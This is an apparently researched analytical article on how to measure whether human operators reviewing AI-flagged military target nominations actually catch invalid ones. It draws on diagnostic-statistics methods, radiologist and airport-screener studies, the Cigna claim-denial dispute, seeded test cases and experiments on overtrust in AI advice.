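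Such terms use up data. With three operators there is none to spare. Four leave six spare quantities, but giving each of their six pairs one term for valid files and another for invalid files would need 12. Choosing the wrong form of dependence is a worse problem. Albert and Dodd (2004) found in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that it can bias the estimates of both error rates and of π, and that with only a few tests, the usual measures of fit may not show which form is right. Two models can therefore fit the same decisions equally well but give different error rates for the operators. With J, K and L, the basic model already fits perfectly, so an analyst would have no reason to add a dependence term.

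Verifying a few cases helps much more. If auditors check 100 of the files that all three operators approved, they should find at most one invalid target if the model is right, but about 12 if half the invalid files look valid. Checking ten of the files that all three rejected would show whether the operators were reacting to the amber mark. Nearly all ten should be invalid in the first two situations, but only about one if the operators were reacting to the mark and a tenth of all nominations were invalid. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* describes follow-up work by Albert and Dodd, who found that verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. The auditors must use sources that could contradict the file, or they will accept the wrong database entry too.

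A commander could also give the operators different sources, so that one judges from imagery, another from intercepts and a third from informants' reports. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors when tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Using different sources would remove the amber mark's influence and some of the shared records. It would not help if the imagery analyst was watching the wrong house because an intercept had named it.

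Restricting an operator's sources also changes what the model measures, because someone who sees only imagery may catch fewer invalid targets than someone with the whole folder. It might be better to let the regular operator work as usual and give the restricted sources to two extra reviewers, whose judgements would be used only for comparison.

### What would a military have to record?

The method needs at least three judgements on the same nomination, each made without seeing the others and logged before anyone discusses the file. A random sample of nominations would be enough. Sending a tenth of all nominations to two extra reviewers would raise the total number of readings by 20 percent. Reviewers should approve or reject each file and rate how suspicious it looks before they see the machine's score. The log has to keep their first answers even if they change their minds later.

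Signatures collected after a discussion are no substitute for independent judgments. If J speaks first and K and L go along with J's decision every time, the log will show complete agreement. Fitting the model to that log would give H = 1 and F = 0 for all three, as if they were infallible, and would class exactly the 17 percent of targets J rejected as invalid.

Sequential sign-off, in which each officer sees only what the previous one approved, has a different fault, which is that it yields too little data for the calculation. J would reject 1,700 of the 10,000 nominations, K would reject 930 of the remaining 8,300, and L would reject 769 of the remaining 7,370, leaving 6,601 approved. The log would hold only these three rejection totals and the approval total, of which three are free to vary, against seven unknowns. Nobody would know which of J's 1,700 rejections K and L would also have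 rejected, and the calculation needs those overlaps. As Walter and Irwig point out, each new stage of this kind adds two unknowns and only one piece of data, so a longer chain of signatures makes the shortfall larger. K and L would also know that a colleague had already approved every file they opened, which would give them a reason to approve it unrelated to the target.

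## Do differences between operators, or in review time, reveal sensitivity?

Having three people judge every file separately takes a lot of work. It takes less to compare operators under the ordinary arrangement, in which several share one stream and each reviews different files. This comparison can reveal differences in sensitivity even if nobody ever learns whether a rejected nomination was valid. Computer logs can add weaker evidence, such as how long each review took.

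### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) developed the comparison in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, which studies how radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Once a patient takes antibiotics, researchers often can't tell whether the diagnosis was right. But if the radiologist misses a real case, the patient usually gets worse and comes back. Researchers can therefore learn the truth only about patients who were not diagnosed, just as they can learn it, at best, only about targets that operators approved. A diagnosis corresponds to a rejection, and a missed case corresponds to an invalid target that the operator approved.

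The X-rays came from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. The main sample has 4,663,840 X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient with no initial diagnosis received one within the next 10 days. X-rays generally went to whichever radiologist was on call, so radiologists working at the same place and time should have received a similar mix of patients.

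After adjustment for differences between patients, a radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed 8.9 percent of patients and one at the 90th percentile diagnosed 12.3 percent. Miss rates ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 percent of patients. Radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more, with each extra percentage point in the diagnosis rate going with an extra 0.29 points in the miss rate (standard error 0.03). If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more should have missed fewer cases.

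Chan and colleagues fitted a model that assumes bell curves, much as signal detection theory does, and in which skill is the correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's true condition. Skill averaged 0.85, with a 10th percentile of 0.76 and a 90th of 0.93. The average radiologist treated a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. This would explain why radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more cases. Someone who reads X-rays poorly and is afraid of missing pneumonia will diagnose more patients to be safe, and still miss more. In the model, giving everyone average skill would cut the variation in diagnosis rates by 39 percent and in miss rates by 78 percent. Those percentages depend on the assumed curves, but the link between diagnosing more and missing more is in the data regardless of the model.

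### The slope test for operators

Suppose nominations reach operators at random, so that each operator receives the same invalid share π. For each operator, an analyst needs the rejection rate, R = 1 − A, and the number of strikes verified as invalid as a share of all nominations that operator received. If investigators find every invalid strike, that share is M = π(1 − H).

Now compare two operators, moving from the one who rejects less to the one who rejects more. Writing Δ for the change,

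ΔM = −πΔH

ΔR = πΔH + (1 − π)ΔF

so the slope of the line between them is

ΔM/ΔR = −πΔH / [πΔH + (1 − π)ΔF]

If the two operators have equal skill, they face the same trade-off between catching invalid targets and wrongly rejecting valid ones. The one who rejects more then has a higher H, a higher F or both, and neither rate is lower. The slope is minus the share of these extra rejections that fall on invalid targets, so it must lie between −1 and 0.

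In this table, operator B and four invented colleagues each receive 1,000 nominations, 100 of them invalid. The analyst sees only the columns for total rejections and invalid targets approved.

| Operator | Invalid rejected | Valid rejected | Total rejected | Invalid approved | Slope from B | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 41 | 9 | 50 | 59 | | 2.1 |
| P | 68 | 45 | 113 | 32 | −0.43 | 2.1 |
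| Q | 30 | 90 | 120 | 70 | +0.16 | 0.8 |
| S | 70 | 4 | 74 | 30 | −1.21 | 3.1 |
| T | 55 | 76 | 131 | 45 | −0.17 | 1.5 |

```
Invalid targets approved
  70 |                                Q
  65 |
  60 |    B
  55 |
  50 |
  45 |                                    T
  40 |
  35 |
  30 |              S              P
     +----------------------------------------
          50        75        100       125
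                 Nominations rejected
```

P has the same sensitivity as B but rejects more readily. Of P's 63 extra rejections, 27 are of invalid targets, which gives the slope of −0.43. Q rejects far more nominations than B yet approves more invalid targets, so Q must be less skilled. S rejects only 24 more nominations than B but approves 29 fewer invalid targets, which is possible only if S is better at telling valid targets from invalid ones.

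T is also less skilled than B, but the slope between them is within the permitted range, so the test does not detect the difference. It can rank only some pairs of operators.

A more serious limit is that the test detects only differences in skill, so a team in which every operator rubber-stamps would pass it. If operators reject files without reading them, at different rates, each operator's rejections contain the same share of invalid targets as the stream. They therefore all lie on a line with a slope of −π, here −0.10, even though d′ is zero for all of them.

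The comparison also requires many nominations. Q approves only 11 more invalid targets per 1,000 nominations than B does, which is about one standard error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, investigators would need to verify the strikes arising from about 7,800 nominations to each operator. The average radiologist in the pneumonia study read only about 1,500 X-rays, but Chan and colleagues could pool data from thousands of radiologists.

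Operators' incentives may also differ from radiologists'. If commanders treat a wrongful rejection as worse than a wrongful approval, less skilled operators may approve more nominations to be safe. The slope would then be negative, and differences in skill would be easier to overlook. In either case, ordering everyone to reject the same share of nominations could backfire. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, setting one fixed threshold for all radiologists made results slightly worse overall, while improving the skill of the weakest radiologists made results better.

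### A colleague who approves everything

The comparison can sometimes also measure the level of sensitivity. If one operator approves everything, the invalid share of that operator's strikes equals π. If an operator approves nearly everything, π lies in a narrow range between M (if all rejected targets were valid) and M + R (if all were invalid).

Suppose a colleague of operator B approves 990 of 1,000 nominations, and 92 of the resulting strikes hit invalid targets. The 10 rejected nominations could be all valid or all invalid, so π is between 9.2 and 10.2 percent. B received the same mix of nominations and approved 59 invalid targets, so B's catch rate is between 36 and 42 percent and d′ is between about 1.7 and 2.2. These estimates don't require investigating any rejected nominations. With only 1,000 nominations per operator, chance would add roughly 20 percentage points of uncertainty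 in either direction to the catch rate, so a real estimate would need longer records. Chan and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate that between 1.5 and 7.3 percent of patients had pneumonia.

### How combat breaks the conditions

Random assignment is the condition most likely to fail. A commander may send doubtful nominations to the most experienced operator, or the night shift may handle a different district. Suppose operator B reviews the usual stream for one month and then, with H and F unchanged, a stream in which 200 of 1,000 nominations are invalid. In the second month B rejects 82 invalid and 8 valid nominations and approves 118 invalid targets. The slope between the two months is about +1.5, so an analyst who mistook the two months for two operators would conclude that the second operator was less skilled.

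Chan and colleagues checked for this by asking whether 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders predicted which radiologist they got. They found small imbalances overall, then repeated the analysis in 44 of the 104 local units, where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists. The slope in those units was 0.34, slightly steeper than in the full sample. A military could check in the same way whether district, target type or the machine's score predicts who receives a file. Better still, it could assign some files at random.

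Investigators must also be equally likely to find each operator's invalid strikes. If they find all of P's but only half of B's, they will count 32 for P and about 30 for B, and P will wrongly appear less skilled. This imbalance would arise if more of P's strikes were in areas that journalists or ground troops can reach. If investigators find half of every operator's invalid strikes, every slope shrinks towards zero, which does not create false alarms but can hide real differences. For example, the slope between B and S would shrink from −1.21 to −0.60 and no longer look unusual.

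Errors that operators and investigators share bias a comparison between operators less than they bias an audit. If every database lists the same wrong address and nobody notices, each operator's recorded count of invalid strikes falls by about the same number, so the slopes between operators hardly change, though the estimated catch rates would still be too high.

The correct answer can also change after the decision. Chan and colleagues estimated that 2.6 percent of at-risk patients who had no detectable pneumonia at first caught it after their X-ray. Strike investigators would similarly have to separate targets that were invalid at approval from those that became invalid before the bomb fell.

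### Can other methods relax these conditions?

Computer scientists call partial verification of training data the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with the experts' judgement. They used 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a call worker chose to investigate. If a model predicted less than a 5 percent chance that workers would investigate a case, the method treats their decision not to investigate as correct.

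That may be reasonable for training a risk model, but it would be circular for measuring an operator. If all operators reject files with a harmless formatting mark, the method would record those targets as invalid and credit everyone with catching them. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave misconceptions shared by experts to future work.

Another approach is to study cases where the truth is learned later, whatever the decision was. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, studied Danish doctors deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for suspected urinary tract infections. The doctors sent urine samples to a laboratory but had to decide before the results came back days later. Results existed for both treated and untreated patients, so partial verification was not a problem among the tested patients.

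Random assignment was also unnecessary. Ribers and Ullrich trained software to predict each patient's test result from records such as age, income and past prescriptions, then compared doctors' decisions after accounting for those predictions. The method works only if the predictions are unbiased for each doctor's patients, and their tests found no sign of bias for nearly all doctors. In targeting, the equivalent of the test result might be a membership list captured months later that covers approved and rejected people equally. The software's predictions would have to be equally accurate for each operator's files, and they might not be if a commander assigned files based on a suspicion that nobody recorded.

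Without ground truth, an analyst can give a range for an operator's catch rate instead of assuming that nominations were assigned at random. Using only operator B's strikes, the analyst can place B's catch rate between 0 and 46 percent. If the analyst also knows that at least 8 percent of B's nominations were invalid, the lower limit rises to 26 percent. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on which nominations B's colleagues received.

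### What rejecting low-scored nominations shows

Targeting software may attach a score to each nomination. If most of the rejections in an operator's log are of low-scored nominations, this shows that the operator pays attention to the score, though a defender of the system could present it as evidence of careful review.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 nominations have low scores, and 65 of the 100 invalid ones are among them. An operator rejects every sixth low-scored file without reading it and approves everything else. Of the 50 rejections, about 11 are invalid and 39 valid, so H is 0.11, F is 0.043 and d′ is about 0.5. The operator's decisions depend slightly on validity, so this isn't strictly rubber-stamping. But all the detection comes from the software, because the operator rejects invalid and valid files at the same rate among those with low scores. A higher cut-off in the software would work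 better.

To find independent detection, an analyst would compare invalid and valid nominations that have the same score. An operator who rejects more of the invalid ones has noticed something that the score doesn't reflect. The comparison needs ground truth, so the analyst can't make it from the log alone.

The reverse inference also fails, because an operator who ignores the score may be reading the folder closely. Ribers and Ullrich split doctors' skill into using recorded data and using what they learn in the clinic, such as symptoms and quick test results. More than a third of the doctors did not use the recorded data, and on average doctors relied more on what they found in the clinic.

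Currie and Macleod (2018) found that doctors whose decisions respond more to information about a patient's condition produce better health outcomes. But a score is only one piece of information, and an operator who responds to it may count the same evidence twice if the software computed it from an intercept that is also in the folder. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mistake among radiologists, who treated AI predictions as statistically independent of their own information. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, and having them did not improve performance on average.

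### What can a reviewer do in a few seconds?

Review time, such as the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, gets a lot of attention because it is easy to grasp. Adults read roughly four words a second, so in 20 seconds an operator could read about 80 words, or read a shorter text and look at a photograph. That is too little time to play a two-minute recording at normal speed or phone the analyst who wrote the file.

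Review time can limit the catch rate. Suppose 60 of 100 invalid nominations contain an error that shows only in a two-minute recording, and the operator never spends more than 20 seconds on a file. Apart from invalid nominations rejected by chance, the operator can catch at most 40.

An operator who caught all 40 and wrongly rejected 9 of 900 valid targets would still have a d′ of about 2.1, the same as operator B. Some errors are obvious at a glance, such as coordinates that fall in the sea, while an hour's reading doesn't help if the folder only repeats one wrong address. A short review therefore limits how much evidence an operator consulted, but no formula converts seconds into d′.

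Average review times are even less informative. An operator who approves 19 files in two seconds each and spends six minutes on the twentieth averages about 20 seconds per file. That could be sensible triage or neglect of 19 files, depending on how the operator chose the twentieth. Recorded time also excludes any reading done before the file was opened on screen and includes time the operator spends talking to someone else while it is open.

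Some evidence links time to skill. Chan and colleagues found that more skilled radiologists spent longer producing their reports, although the reports were shorter, and suggested that effort may contribute to skill. Ribers and Ullrich found that clinics with more patients per doctor made less use of the recorded data, which is consistent with the concern that a heavy caseload leaves less time for reading. Both results are correlations across doctors, and neither establishes a minimum time for a competent review.

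### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

A dispute over American health insurance shows how much we can learn from review times. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx. Software flags claims in which the procedure doesn't match an accepted diagnosis, and company doctors sign off on the denials. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50. A follow-up article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group, reports that company dashboards from the same year listed an expected time of four minutes for approving expensive care in advance.

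Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete", then defended PxDx in a press release as a way to speed up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures (Cigna, 2023). Its website says that the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, in Becker's, reports Cigna's statement that each of these claims is reviewed individually and that no more than 50 are sent to a doctor at a time.

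The dispute is now in court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna answers that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, repeats the figure as an allegation and makes no finding on it. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still taking testimony in August 2026, and the trial was set for November 2027.

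If the figure is right, a doctor had time to read about five words per claim. That might be enough to see that two codes don't match, but not to consult a medical record. Cigna's list of what its doctors reviewed doesn't mention medical records either. The doctors would have missed any wrongful denial they could detect only by reading the record. ProPublica describes one such denial, of a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the patient's record and found the test justified.

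The figure still doesn't give the doctors' sensitivity. The 300,000 cases are all denials, so they don't show how often a doctor overruled the software. The 94 percent figure describes how the software sorted claims before any doctor saw them. Successful appeals reveal some wrongful denials, but a Cigna document estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal. As with strikes, most mistakes would stay out of the record unless somebody complained.

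### What better logs could show

A log of the evidence each operator opened is more informative than review time. It could record which pages appeared on screen, whether the operator played the intercept or enlarged the image, and whether anyone asked the analyst a question. An operator who never plays recordings can catch a mistranslation only by luck or from another source. If investigators know what kinds of error occur, they can use the log to work out which ones each operator had a chance of noticing.

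Logs can also show whether difficult cases take longer to review. Someone other than the operator should define difficulty in advance, for instance as a conflict between two sources in the folder. If operators spend no longer on contradictory folders than on straightforward ones of the same length, they are probably not noticing the contradictions. Longer reviews of contradictory folders suggest that operators notice the contradictions, but don't show that they then decide correctly.

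The most useful comparison is between approved targets that investigators later find to be valid and those they find to be invalid. Suppose operator B typically spent 90 seconds on each of the 59 invalid targets B approved and 40 seconds on each of the 891 valid ones, with folders of similar length. The extra time suggests that something about the invalid files troubled B, who approved them anyway. That points to a high criterion for rejecting targets, although the approvals alone would suggest that B couldn't detect the errors. Operator A, who never opens a file, should show no such difference.

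All of these measures work best when operators have no reason to game them. If a commander starts disciplining people for unopened pages, operator A can click through every page without reading any, and the log will look like a careful reviewer's.

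## What do tests with known answers show?

A seeded nomination is an invalid target that a tester plants among an operator's ordinary files, as a test with a known answer, to measure the operator's catch rate. Detecting one is much harder to fake than a log of opened pages. Because the tester made the target up, nobody has to investigate it afterwards, and a rejected test is as informative as an approved one. Seeding therefore avoids partial verification. Its weakness is that operators may treat planted cases differently from real ones.

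The idea of testing operators with known answers is older than targeting software. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use such tests on a large scale.

### Planted guns at the airport

Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item is a fake. If it is, the software removes it and the screener examines the bag again. Otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. When a screener overlooks a fake, the system records a miss and an ordinary bag goes through.

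In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport between 2015 and 2019. The software added a fake threat to the X-ray images of 2.9 percent of bags, using libraries of about 1,000 pictures, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures each year. The screeners knew they were being monitored. Under EU rules, those who score below a threshold need extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

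It took many tests to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year. The number needed rose over time because most screeners came to catch nearly all the planted images, so their scores differed less. The screeners may have become better at the job or more familiar with the images, but the researchers could not tell which from the data.

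The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their bags. These tests help show whether catching planted images predicts catching real threats. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of 1,184 tests, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so someone who catches 90 percent of planted images will probably catch fewer than 90 percent of real threats. The scores therefore seem more useful for ranking screeners than for estimating how much each one misses.

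Part of that gap may arise because some planted items are easy to recognise as fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 screeners judged 34 percent of 600 planted images from their own airport to have visible faults or show an unrealistic scene. In interviews, screeners gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse. If 34 percent of operator B's seeded nominations were similarly flawed, and B recognised all of those as tests and caught 41 percent of the rest, B's measured catch rate would be 61 percent.

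Despite their size, the airport's records can't be used to calculate d′. The system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags rejected, and screeners had rejected many of those because passengers had left liquids or electronics in them. Some systems instead show complete images of prepared bags, including harmless ones, so an airport can measure false alarms too.

### What would 50 seeded nominations reveal?

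Suppose a tester plants 50 invalid nominations and the operator rejects 20 of them. The estimated catch rate is 40 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 28 and 54 percent, and halving the error would take 200 planted cases. Telling operator B from operator A, who rejects one file in twenty without reading any, takes far fewer. If the tester plants 20 cases and treats four or more catches as a sign of B, the chance of mistaking either operator for the other is below 2 percent. At the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, an operator would meet 20 planted cases in about 700 files and 50 in about 1,700.

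Measuring the wrongful rejection rate F requires many nominations that are known to be valid. Operator B rejects only 1 valid nomination in 100, so B would reject none of 50 valid test cases about 60 percent of the time. If B rejected one of the 50, F could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 percent. With H at 0.40, d′ could then be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.4.

The overall rejection rate in the ordinary approval log is an upper limit on F, because an operator who does better than chance rejects valid nominations less often than nominations in general. Operator B rejects 5 percent of live nominations. If planted cases put B's catch rate at 0.41, then d′ is at least z(0.41) − z(0.05), or about 1.4. Operator A catches 5 percent of planted cases and rejects 5 percent of everything, so A's minimum is zero. A few dozen planted cases can therefore set a lower limit on sensitivity, which an approval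 rate alone can't do. This only works if the operator catches real errors about as often as planted ones.

A tester who has measured both H and F can also estimate the invalid share of the live nominations, by rearranging the equation for the approval rate:

π = (1 − A − F)/(H − F)

For operator B, this gives (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.41 − 0.01) = 0.10. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in F. If F had been 0.03 in the test, π would have been about 0.05.

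There is also evidence against the assumption behind d′ that suspicion varies equally for valid and invalid targets. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional screeners inspect bags normally and then under instructions to flag them more readily. Their d′ was lower when they flagged more readily, although a change of instructions shouldn't affect anyone's ability to see a knife. A second experiment with 124 screeners suggested that suspicion varies about twice as much for bags with a prohibited item as for harmless bags, possibly because some items are much harder to spot than others. Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second measure alongside d′:

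d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of suspicion for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones, and they suggest setting it to 0.5. If target files behave like bags, operator B's d_a is about 1.2. Suppose a commander orders B to be stricter, and B starts rejecting 15 percent of valid nominations. B would catch 66 percent of the invalid ones, not the 86 percent that the simpler model predicts. B's d′ would drop from 2.1 to about 1.45 even though B's ability had not declined, while d_a would stay the same.

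### Planting tests among live targets

A missed fake at an airport harms nobody, but an approved nomination is permission to attack a place. Somebody therefore has to stop every test case before it reaches a weapon, without letting the operator see how. The tester could attach a hidden marker that blocks the file at the next step, or have a colleague check each approval against a secret list. Either safeguard can fail if staff copy the coordinates into another program or read them out over the phone. Coordinates in empty desert would be safer, but the imagery would reveal the test. An invented command post might also end up in a database and mislead a later reviewer. A cautious commander would probably allow seeding only early, while a nomination is still a candidate and days away from any strike.

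Another risk is that feedback will falsely reassure operators. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that the bag contains no fake one. Similarly, an operator who queries a doubtful nomination and learns that it isn't a test may become more confident that the target is valid. Holding back the results until the end of the operator's shift would be safer.

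A diligent operator can also discover that a planted case is fake without noticing the error it contains, by looking up the address or phoning the analyst who supposedly wrote the file. To prevent this, the tester would have to brief the analyst and add false entries to the records, which makes contamination more likely. Without that preparation, seeding mainly tests what operators notice inside the folder.

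The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners must detect. An airport can photograph real guns, but a military knows mostly about the targeting errors that were later discovered. If a tester plants only files that contradict themselves, the result doesn't measure how well operators detect an error that every database repeats, such as an old address.

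Finally, seeding changes how many invalid nominations operators expect. People report a target less readily when it is rare, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this mainly as a shift in the criterion, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Adding invalid nominations shifts the criterion the other way. Suppose 2 percent of live nominations are invalid and a tester adds 50 invalid ones to every 1,000. The invalid share rises to 6.7 percent. An operator with B's sensitivity and starting criterion who fully adjusted to the new share would catch 64 percent of invalid nominations instead of 41 percent, and would wrongly reject 4 percent of valid ones instead of 1 percent. The test would then overstate the share of invalid nominations the operator catches when there is no seeding.

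The tester could keep the share of invalid nominations at 2 percent by also adding 2,450 valid test nominations, but that would more than triple the workload. Planting one invalid case per 1,000 nominations would hardly change the share, but an operator would then have to review 50,000 nominations to see 50 tests.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, hoped that heavy seeding would make people better at finding tumours. Their volunteers looked for a faint letter, or in a second experiment a fuzzy disc, which appeared in 4 percent of the images. In one arrangement, two people read each image, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person read each image, but extra images with planted targets raised the share containing a target to 44 percent. Chen and Howe told the volunteers about the planted targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.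 In the second experiment, both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate were higher with seeding, and d′ was about the same. The first experiment gave only weak evidence of a higher d′ with seeding. The two arrangements also differed in how many people read each image, so this isn't a clean test of seeding, but a criterion shift would fit most earlier work.

A commander who wants stricter review might welcome that shift. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one set of experiments tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, though they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe add that, in the same research, showing people one kind of tool often made them better at finding a rare tool, but showing them water bottles often didn't help them find guns. So planting wrong addresses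 may not make an operator more alert to mistaken identities.

### Exercises and closed cases

Testing away from the live queue removes the risk of an accidental strike. In an exercise, the designers know every answer and can include as many valid and invalid targets as they like. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, put 22 US Army drone operators in a flight simulator with software that signalled enemy armoured vehicles. Ten percent of the alerts were false for half the operators, and 30 percent for the other half. The operators had to check each alert and confirm or deny that a vehicle was there, a task close to reviewing nominations. But the published results cover how much the operators trusted the software, not the share of false alerts they caught. The study would have measured detection directly if it had also reported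 H and F.

People in an exercise know they are being tested and usually have fewer distractions than in combat. An operator who misses obvious errors in an exercise will probably miss them in combat too, but a good score doesn't guarantee that an operator will do as well there.

A military could also test operators on old folders from cases where investigators later established whether the target was valid. These folders contain real evidence, including the shared errors that a tester would struggle to invent. Somebody would have to restore each folder to its state at the time of the decision. The operators must also not recognise the case, which rules out famous mistakes such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

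Closed cases are a biased sample, however. Most known invalid targets come from strikes that went wrong, so at least one operator has already approved them. Of the 100 invalid nominations that reached operator B, the archive would contain at most the 59 that B approved, and other operators would probably find those harder than the 41 that B rejected. The replayed catch rate would then be too low. Following up a random sample of rejected nominations, as in an audit, would supply some of the missing cases. The bias matters less for comparing two groups of operators, or two versions of a screen, because everyone reads the same folders.

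### West Point cadets and wrong advice

The best-known military experiments with known answers test whether people change a judgement when a machine contradicts it, which is slightly different from detecting invalid targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university.

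Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they answered, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

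The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the participants could check all three features against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Refused right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

These percentages are easy to misread because the totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In an analysis restricted to wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the predicted rate of following it is 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The cadets still do better, by about the same factor as in the original percentages.

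These counts can't give a trustworthy d′. The design implies that about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had right advice, so 229 refusals would mean they refused right advice 89 percent of the time. But cadets could only truly refuse right advice when their own first answer was wrong, and in practice they had been right 77 percent of the time. The 229 must therefore include many rounds in which cadets already agreed with the advice and kept their answer. If we treat wrong advice as the signal and refusal as the response, the counts give H ≈ 0.92, F ≈ 0.89 and a d′ of only 0.2, which would make the cadets look almost unable to recognise wrong advice. The same problem undermines the paper's finding that both groups refused right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

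A rough correction is possible for the wrong advice, because it can only contradict a right answer. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted about 200 right answers, and the cadets switched to the wrong answer in 10 percent of those cases. The same calculation gives about 35 percent for the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues, who also doubt some early reporting on Lavender, suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, but say their experiment can't prove it. Or the cadets may have been better at the task. The civilians got 52 percent right in practice, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out. The civilians also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025,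 when AI tools were far more familiar.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as still in testing, although both kinds of source were wrong equally often. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were accurate. In the experiment, the reassuring label made the cadets more deferential without making the advice any better. An official accuracy figure for a targeting system might have the same effect.

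### Random advice from a robot

Two earlier experiments found much more deference. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 adults online. The experimenters first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction that a drone strike causes. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

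When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58 percent of cases and the online group in 67 percent. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent among the students and from 65 to 41 percent online. UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024) reports this as a fall from about 70 to about 50 percent in people's final choices, but that covers only the rounds with a disagreement. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so the students' accuracy over all rounds was probably about 63 percent.

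The students may have had some ability to recognise bad advice. If their first answers were equally accurate in all rounds, the averages imply that they resisted the robot 47 percent of the time when it was wrong and 28 percent when it was right, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. The same calculation gives the online group a slightly negative d′, but Holbrook and colleagues report that people in both experiments yielded to the robot less often when their first answer had been right. The assumption presumably fails for the online group, so the 0.5 is only a rough guess.

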